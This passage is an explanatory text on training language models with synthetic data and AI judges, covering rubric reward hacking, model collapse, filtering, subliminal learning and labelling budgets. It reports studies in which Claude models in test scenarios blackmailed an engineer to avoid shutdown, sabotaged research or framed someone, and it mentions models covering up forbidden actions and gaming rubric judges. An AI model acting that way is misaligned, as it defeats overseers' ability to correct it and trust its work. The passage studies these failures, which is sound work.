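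The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for correctness or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a letter should mention, but not every way it could mislead. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench also favor inclusion, though less strongly, at 76.1% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. They didn't test the explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics and training again.

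*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes correcting defects in the rubric before RL begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't supply the missing criterion about the release clause.

### Do models all write the same letter?

Asking a model for more training letters may not produce the variety a developer wants. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers that a program can compare. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

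Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Mixing letters from several models may therefore add less variety than a developer would expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than these pairs, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

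In the reply's own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so without human answers to the same prompt it is unclear whether the models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings varied in more independent directions, with a measure of that number rising from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. For the baker, asking for letters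 from a blunt lawyer and a cautious one would probably vary the wording and make the most common approach less frequent, but it might not produce a new line of advice.

Resampling the same prompt with a different random seed adds less variety, since the 50 responses in each of Jiang and colleagues' tests were already separate random samples. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Varying the facts is more promising. If one client needs cash this week and another can wait three years for a trial, their letters ought to differ in substance. Real files are the best source of such differences, because a model that invents the clients may repeat itself in those details too. Sameness matters more if the developer trains later models on these letters, since variety can shrink further with each generation.

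### People who review a model's labels

A developer might try to save money on human judgement by having a model label the letters and people check the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review with 410 crowdworkers. The excerpts they read came from community conversations, and 200 of them were about vaccine decisions in New York. Workers labelled each excerpt with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others did not.

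When workers saw GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen, compared with 40% when workers did not see them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 occurrences to 19, so a researcher counting people's reasons for getting vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion.

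The reviewed labels also made GPT-4 look much better, with an average F1 score of 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, compared with 0.47 against the independent labels. Having five reviewers did not help, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Their agreement would look like evidence that the labels were reliable.

Reviewing GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers did feel more confident when they had suggestions.

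Some of the suggestions may have been right, in which case workers who accepted them were correcting real oversights. The experiment had no expert labels to check this against. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. A lawyer who knows the baker's file probably would, but one who reviews 60 letters in an afternoon might not. The developer could test this by having lawyers label some letters before they see the model's verdict, then comparing those labels with the ones lawyers give after seeing it.

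### Values and character

Suppose the baker's own electrician wrote a report that blames faulty wiring for some of the damage, and she asks whether she can keep it out of the case. A model's answer depends on its values as well as its legal knowledge. Developers can't collect labels for every such dilemma, so some write down principles and have a model produce examples based on them. Anthropic used this approach for harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI and later for its models' character.

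*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In fictional test scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved this way in 22% of tests.

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. SFT on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about transparency and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. These responses gave more of the ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate after training fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

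A very different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The pipeline starts from one section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Claude invents a situation, drafts and improves the user's message, and writes a reply. It then compares the reply with that section and rewrites it. Without this rewrite, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from revising the reply against the constitution.

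The team also trained a model on longer texts, including synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. Few of them resembled the tests, but the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The two datasets led to similar scores on the original test but very different results on other kinds of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations gave the best overall result on those audits.

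Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same poor generalisation with their test-like data, but their better methods generalised to the audits they ran. Those methods look like a real improvement, though the audits covered a limited set of situations and the experiments used older models. Lindsey's remark is a reason to expect failures in other situations.

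More recent experiments are encouraging for measurable failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise the training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer audits. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could see whether a method worked because all ten problems already had public benchmarks, but no benchmark exists for most of what makes advice good.

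### The parts of a letter that a program can check

Open-ended tasks often contain parts with definite answers. A program can check the amount of the baker's offer, the deadline and the $30,000 estimate, and look up whether every case the letter cites exists. Combining such checks with rubrics seems to work well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

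Reverse construction can make more of the letter checkable. A developer could take an ordinary settlement, insert a release clause, and check whether each letter warns the client about it. If the developer inserted 50 kinds of trap at random places, the model would have to read the whole document instead of learning to look for one clause. This would cover much of what a junior lawyer checks, but only for traps that someone thought to include.

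Judges are also improving, and training with better ones does less harm. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the panel rated overall quality without the rubric. Training with the weak judge lowered these ratings by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on scientific ones, while training with the strong judge lowered them by 0.95 and 0.31. The strong judge was an open model, and more capable ones now exist. Even in the best case, though, the panel preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time without the rubric.

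### Better letters or a better-pleased judge?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias involves features such as length, flattery and statements in a response that it meets the criteria. A score can rise without any improvement in true quality, which nobody can observe directly.

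One test is to grade the model throughout training with a second, stronger judge from another model family. If the second judge is simply stricter, its scores will be lower by a constant amount. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a constant difference can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. When the scores diverge this way, the model is probably learning to score well with the first judge. If both rise, the result is less clear, because both judges may have overlooked the release clause.

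Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as training succeeds. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores continued to rise. A developer can use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric has the right criteria.

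To check whether training has improved the model's letters, the developer needs experts who work without the rubric. Lawyers who have read the settlement could compare letters from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and write down every error they find. If they prefer the later letters and find fewer errors in them, the work has improved. If they find the later letters more complete but less accurate, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric.

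Outcomes would be even stronger evidence, although one case shows very little. If the letters give 500 clients a 60% chance of winning and all of them go to trial, about 300 should win. If only 200 do, the letters were too optimistic, even if the judge rated them highly. Most disputes settle, so a firm might need years to collect that many trials. It could find out much sooner how many clients had to call back to ask what the letter advised them to do.

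## Errors that accumulate when models train on model output

In any domain, a model trained on another model's output can repeat that model's errors and add its own. For example, a law firm could train a model on its lawyers' letters, have it write more letters, and train the next model on those. One round may do little harm, but errors can accumulate if the firm keeps repeating the process.

### How a rare category disappears

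Suppose the firm has 1,000 letters, and two of them warn the client about a release clause. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new letters, so each new letter has a 0.2% chance of containing the warning. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. If that happens, the next model's training data has no examples of the warning, so the model can't learn to include it.

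If some warnings survive, the next model learns the new proportion, which might be one or four in 1,000. The average number of warnings across many experiments stays at two, but in any single experiment, warnings that disappear never return. The chance that they have disappeared is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten. Every model in this example copies its training data's proportions perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from sampling.

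Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the same argument to show that if each round trains only on the previous round's output, eventually only one category remains. They call the loss of rare content "early model collapse". In late collapse, the output varies little and barely resembles the original data. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

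To test this on a language model, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For every block of 64 tokens, the model generated the next 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The team then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They measured each model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) on real text. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later rounds used no real data. When each round included 10% of the original data, the model got only slightly worse.

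In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Overall, the generated text became more predictable to the first model, but it also included more passages that the first model would almost never have written. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

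The team generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so rare content probably disappeared faster than it would have with random sampling.

### Keeping the real data

Developers rarely throw away the old data each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data with keeping all of it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The error on test stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to all the earlier stories.

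The larger training set doesn't fully explain this. When the team replaced the old data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also model output, and it only had to come from outside the loop.

For linear regression, the researchers could calculate the error exactly. With d inputs, T examples per round and noise variance σ², the error after n rounds is

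replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds 1/i² times the first model's squared error. The sum of these terms in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if the data are replaced, and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

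At the law firm, the two real letters with the warning would stay in the training set, so the warning could never disappear, but it could become very rare. After nine synthetic batches without it, the warning would appear in two letters out of 10,000.

Adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, and the models slowly got worse even though all the real photographs stayed in the training data. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

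### Filtering with an outside signal

A developer can also remove bad examples before each round. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the model was poor at picking it out, since the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

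A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated them. When a program first removed every answer that was off by more than 1%, the new model's accuracy nearly doubled.

The team also derived how good a filter has to be in a simplified case with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the filter accepts a right label, and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Training succeeds if

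p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

which is the condition for right labels to outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With no filter, the limit is 50%. If the filter accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 90%. This assumes that the errors are scattered at random, so it doesn't cover a model that omits the release clause every time.

The results for news summaries were less encouraging for reducing human labeling. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of human-written summaries, then used it to summarize all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human versions, and a model trained on those beat one trained on all the human summaries. But this filter required a human summary of every article.

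Using Llama 3 as the filter worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Filtering by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better, perhaps because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. As with judges, a model's general ability doesn't guarantee that it filters well. All these experiments covered only one round of filtering.

### Where repeated filtering ends

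Over many rounds, the filter's errors matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression model that generates data, keeps what a filter accepts, and retrains on it. The filter accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth. Removing outliers this way reduces variance, but it also pulls the model towards the filter's estimate. The paper proves that, with enough data in each round, the model ends up at that estimate, whether or not it is correct.

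Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to the filter's estimate, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then rises to 0.5 and 0.75, approaching 1 with further rounds. The final model is better than the original but worse than the model after two rounds. If the model had started at 10.5, every round would have made it worse.

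Yi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The first generator trained on 500 real images. Each round, a filter kept the 10% of its output that looked most real. Quality improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real ones. The filter had also trained on those 60,000 images, so the process was passing what it had learned from them to the generators. Filters trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or to worse images.

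The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the filter rejecting kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly. Filtering can therefore cause the loss of rare content it is meant to prevent. Repeated filtering by a judge that favours long responses would presumably also make the responses in the training data longer each round.

A second regression analysis, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), also finds that filtering can steadily remove a model's initial error. However, its filter accepts anything within a fixed tolerance of the true answer, so the analysis can't confirm or refute the result about biased filters. It does add conditions for filtering to help at all.

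As long as the generated answers vary by more than the filter's tolerance, the part of the squared error that comes from the first model shrinks each round by a factor proportional to (tolerance/variation)⁴. If the answers hardly vary, the filter mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handles well, so the model learns little from them. A very strict filter also leaves fewer examples. In a test on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, the error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance, though noise in the ratings may have contributed to this result. Developers should therefore check which questions survive the filter as well as how many answers are right.

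### Is collapse an outdated worry?

Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He attributes it mostly to loops in which one model trains on its own unfiltered output, and says developers avoid it by mixing in real data, using several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering well.

The experiments support him on severe collapse, in which a model's output degenerates into irrelevant text about jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the real data prevented most of the damage to OPT-125m. When Yi and colleagues retrained a small model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, its score fluctuated around the starting value even without a filter.

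Gradual losses are a more current concern. The image models stopped producing glasses even though all the real data stayed in their training set, and a biased filter can also cause drift. Using several teacher models helps less when they give similar responses, as different models do on open-ended prompts. Removing duplicates reduces the share of common content but can't restore content that has disappeared. These losses may hardly affect an average score, so a developer could miss them while the model appears to improve.

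### Synthetic text in pretraining

Shumailov and colleagues were mainly worried about pretraining, since models' output is now part of the web text that later models learn from. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. To find out when adding it helps, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

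A 7-billion-parameter model produced two main kinds of text. It rewrote real web pages, either as clearer prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. The table compares each mixture with web text alone for 1-billion-parameter models.

| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | About the same | Better | Better |
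| Generated textbooks | Much worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Models trained on large datasets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the data was rewritten text than when they trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and datasets, and it grew as they got larger.

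The difference probably arises because a rewritten page keeps the facts of a real one, while a textbook chapter contains only what the generator can supply. Text from an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator gave no further improvement.

These results contradict a theoretical prediction, which Kang and colleagues cite, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. But the web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning up bad pages. The study also measured how well models predict text, which may not match how useful they are. It covered only one round, and a 30% share of synthetic data that helps once could have a different effect if the next generator trains on the result.

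### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even data with no visible errors can change a model in unwanted ways. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that seems to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

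1. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 145, 267, 389.
3. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

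The student names cats more often than before. One reply was "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. A plausible explanation is that copies of the same model share internal links between a preference for cats and small changes in the numbers they produce, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also shifts its preference. Later experiments still use a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), for example, every student is a fresh copy of the base model.

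In repeated training, a developer often uses one version of a model to generate data for another version built on the same base. Because the two versions share a base, an unwanted trait in the first could reach the second even if the data were only sums or lists of numbers.

Filtering by content doesn't remove the trait, because no individual example contains it. Suppose the cat-loving teacher follows 412 with 533 slightly more often than an ordinary model would. A judge model or a person checking for animals would accept the list, because the signal is in how often such sequences appear across thousands of lists. Nief and colleagues cite work that traced the effect to tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. Excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect, but finding them requires comparing the two models' predictions rather than reading the text.

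Later work reproduced the effect, but not reliably. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main result for a Qwen model, with some differences in the size of the effect. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a prompted trait transferred to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and the team then developed a more robust method.

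Nief and colleagues found that the result depended on how the student was trained. The original experiments on open models used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the model's weights fixed and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. A Qwen student normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also largely depended on the system prompt. Without its usual system prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

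The team concludes that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. This is reassuring for developers who train all the weights, though most of the evidence comes from harmless preferences in small models. OpenAI's models also showed the effect reliably, and the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments cover only one transfer from teacher to student, so it is unclear whether a trait would grow, fade or stay the same over several rounds.

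### Monitoring each round

A developer needs to set up several measurements before the first round to notice these failures. The law firm could begin by setting aside a few hundred real letters, with lawyers' judgements of them. The firm must never use these letters for training, as examples in prompts, or to tune the filter. A random sample might include no release clauses, so the firm should add extra letters from rare categories.

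Each round, the developer tests the new model on the cases behind these letters and runs the current filter on the letters. If the filter accepts 95% of the good letters about payment but only 60% of the good ones about release clauses, it is removing useful training data.

The next step is to count rare categories in the generated data, before and after filtering. If release clauses should appear in 0.2% of 10,000 letters, the expected count is 20. Chance alone shifts that by about 4 or 5, so 16 would be unremarkable but 5 would be too low to put down to chance. If the count is normal before filtering and low afterwards, the filter is removing those letters. The same tool should sort the letters into categories each time, since a change in the tool could look like a change in the data.

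Duplicate rates should count near-copies as well as exact ones. They should be compared with the rate in a real sample of the same size, because larger collections contain more duplicates.

Finally, the developer compares each round's model with the first round's as well as the previous round's. A model that loses 2% of its accuracy each round seems almost unchanged between rounds, but after ten rounds it has lost 18%. The comparison should include a fixed list of questions unrelated to the training task, asked both with and without the system prompt that customers will use.

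| Measure | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's results on the reserved real cases | Falling accuracy, including drift towards a biased filter | Losses in categories with few or no cases |
| Filter's verdicts on the reserved real letters | Rejection of good but unusual work | Bad synthetic letters that the filter accepts |
| Counts of rare categories | Early collapse | Rare content that nobody listed, and errors within a category |
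| Duplicate rate | Shrinking variety and late collapse | The same advice in different words |
| Fixed questions, compared with the first round | Slow drift and transmitted traits | Traits that no question brings out |

The reserved letters lose their value as a test if the firm uses them every week to choose a model, because it will gradually select models that happen to do well on those letters. The firm can keep a second set for occasional checks. The law also changes, so lawyers have to review the old judgements from time to time.

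If the count of release-clause warnings reaches zero, generating more letters with the current model may not bring them back. The firm should return to an earlier round and add real letters that contain the warning.

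## Dividing a labelling budget between people and models

Putting real letters back into a training set costs money, and so does having lawyers review the model's letters. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to divide it between people and models. That decision depends on the price of each kind of label and on how much one more label of that kind would improve the model.

### The same money spent both ways

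Comparisons of human and synthetic labels usually use the same number of examples of each, but Banerjee and colleagues spent the same amount of money on each. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to answer everyday requests and to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the preference pairs.

The team priced a human pair at $1.30, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization.

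| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Almost all the cost of the synthetic data came from judging. For the helpfulness dataset, writing the conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, or 98.5% of the total, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote matched the majority 91.9% of the time. Using 8 votes would have saved about $790, enough to pay for a generator about 50 times as expensive. That might have been a better use of the money, but the team didn't test it.

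The trained models responded to 2,048 test prompts, and another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared their responses with reference responses from existing datasets. Each trained model's score is its win rate, the share of these comparisons that it won.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness and the first $100 on summarization. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The team recommends counting unfinished responses as an early warning because it costs almost nothing.

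At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source. At $13,000, human data from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summaries. It won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 52% after training on 10,000.

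Training on one human source, Stanford Human Preferences, left all three models with lower win rates than they had before training. Its labels are inferred from Reddit scores, which depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and its responses are forum comments, not an assistant's answers. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score didn't bring win rates back to their untrained level.

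The team also tried mixing the sources, spending 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. For helpfulness, the 95% split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. Even the 99% split buys more synthetic pairs than human ones. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56% with the mixtures, lower than with either source alone.

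### How far to trust these results

The summarization result is the least certain because a model graded every comparison, and its instructions put format and brevity first. A summary was supposed to lose if it repeated itself, included the model's planning or was longer than the post, even if it covered more. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human data, so some of the synthetic advantage may come from tidier output. On helpfulness, the models trained on synthetic data also wrote much shorter responses, so a judge's usual preference for longer responses can't explain their higher win rates there.

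Two authors checked the grader by each labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the grader agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points. A check this small would expose a useless grader, but it could easily miss one that favoured models trained on synthetic data by five points. It therefore can't settle close results, such as whether human data overtakes synthetic data at $13,000. On summaries, the two authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time, which is another reason for caution about that task.

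Using an old price for human labels mainly affects the estimate of the budget at which human data wins. The $1.30 a pair covers only the annotators' pay, and Lambert's estimate for 2026 ranges from about $1 to more than $10. At $10 a pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $100,000 instead of $13,000. The ranking at small budgets depends much less on the price, because a developer with $1,000 could buy 10,000 human pairs only if annotators charged 10 cents a pair.

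The generator had only 8 billion parameters, which weakens any general claim that gains from synthetic data level off early. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of their synthetic data and say that a stronger generator might raise it. Human data might then outperform synthetic data only at an even larger budget, or not at all.

The training settings also put the smallest human datasets at a disadvantage. The team used batches of 16 and two passes over the data throughout, so 76 pairs gave a model only about ten updates in each stage. More passes might have helped. Even so, a developer with less than $1,000 and an everyday task should probably start with synthetic data.

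### What expert labels cost in 2026

Crowdworkers' preference labels are at the cheap end of the market. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October 2026. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more, and lists coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists among the people hired. They usually work through brokers such as Mercor and Surge, which supply companies including OpenAI and Meta.

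Most contractors probably earn far less than these rates suggest. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or 20 minutes' pay at the advertised rate for attorneys.

凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes an unemployed writer who accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor and joined several hundred people on one project. They wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to another worker for review. The project paused after the writer's second day and was soon cancelled.

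Lambert gave no figures for how much companies spend on human data, but Mercor's revenue is a partial indication. The Information reported that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. The figures don't separate preference labels from other work.

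Paying an expert to write grading criteria can be worth the price because a judge model can reuse them. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and spends three hours writing a question, an ideal answer and a rubric, for a total of $1,200. If a judge model uses the rubric to score 160 attempts, the lawyer's work costs $7.50 per attempt. If the lawyer instead spent half an hour reading each attempt, the work would cost $200 per attempt.

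### Sending people the hard cases

In the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested, people and models labelled separate sets of examples, so the human labels corrected none of the judge's mistakes. The synthetic pairs were also much more numerous and dominated training. A developer can instead have people relabel examples from the synthetic dataset. But if the judge is right on 75% of pairs, three-quarters of the human labels on a random sample will only confirm the judge's choice. People will correct more mistakes for the same money if they relabel the pairs that the judge probably got wrong.

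Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain which comparisons are most useful for training a reward model. With a single feature, such as how specific a response is, the information from one label is

p(1 − p) × d²,

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and d is how much the two responses differ on the feature. For the same d, a pair with p = 0.5 provides about five times as much information as one with p = 0.95. But two letters that differ only by a comma also have p close to 0.5, and a label on them is worthless because d is almost zero. The best pairs for annotators differ in substance but seem about equally good. The choice of annotator matters too, since a physician's label on a medical answer is likely to be more reliable than a crowdworker's.

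Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the pairs that a judge has probably mislabelled:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, then scores the same pairs. Each pair's margin is the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other.
3. The pipeline sorts the pairs by margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern, so the pipeline keeps it. A very negative margin means that the label contradicts the pattern, so the pipeline reverses it. People label pairs with less extreme negative margins.
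4. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, repeated four times each, and on the pairs with high margins. Many doubtful pairs in between are left out.
5. The process repeats with the new reward model.

The team ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled about a quarter of the pairs in the part the team worked on, which is 6% of all the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 7% of those in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6% for dialogue and 88.0% for summaries, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o. At $1.30 per label, labelling 6% of the 161,000 dialogue pairs (about 9,700) would cost $12,600, while labelling all of them would cost $209,000.

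The team then trained models with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model to the model after SFT alone.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People on all pairs | 55.7 | 60.2 |

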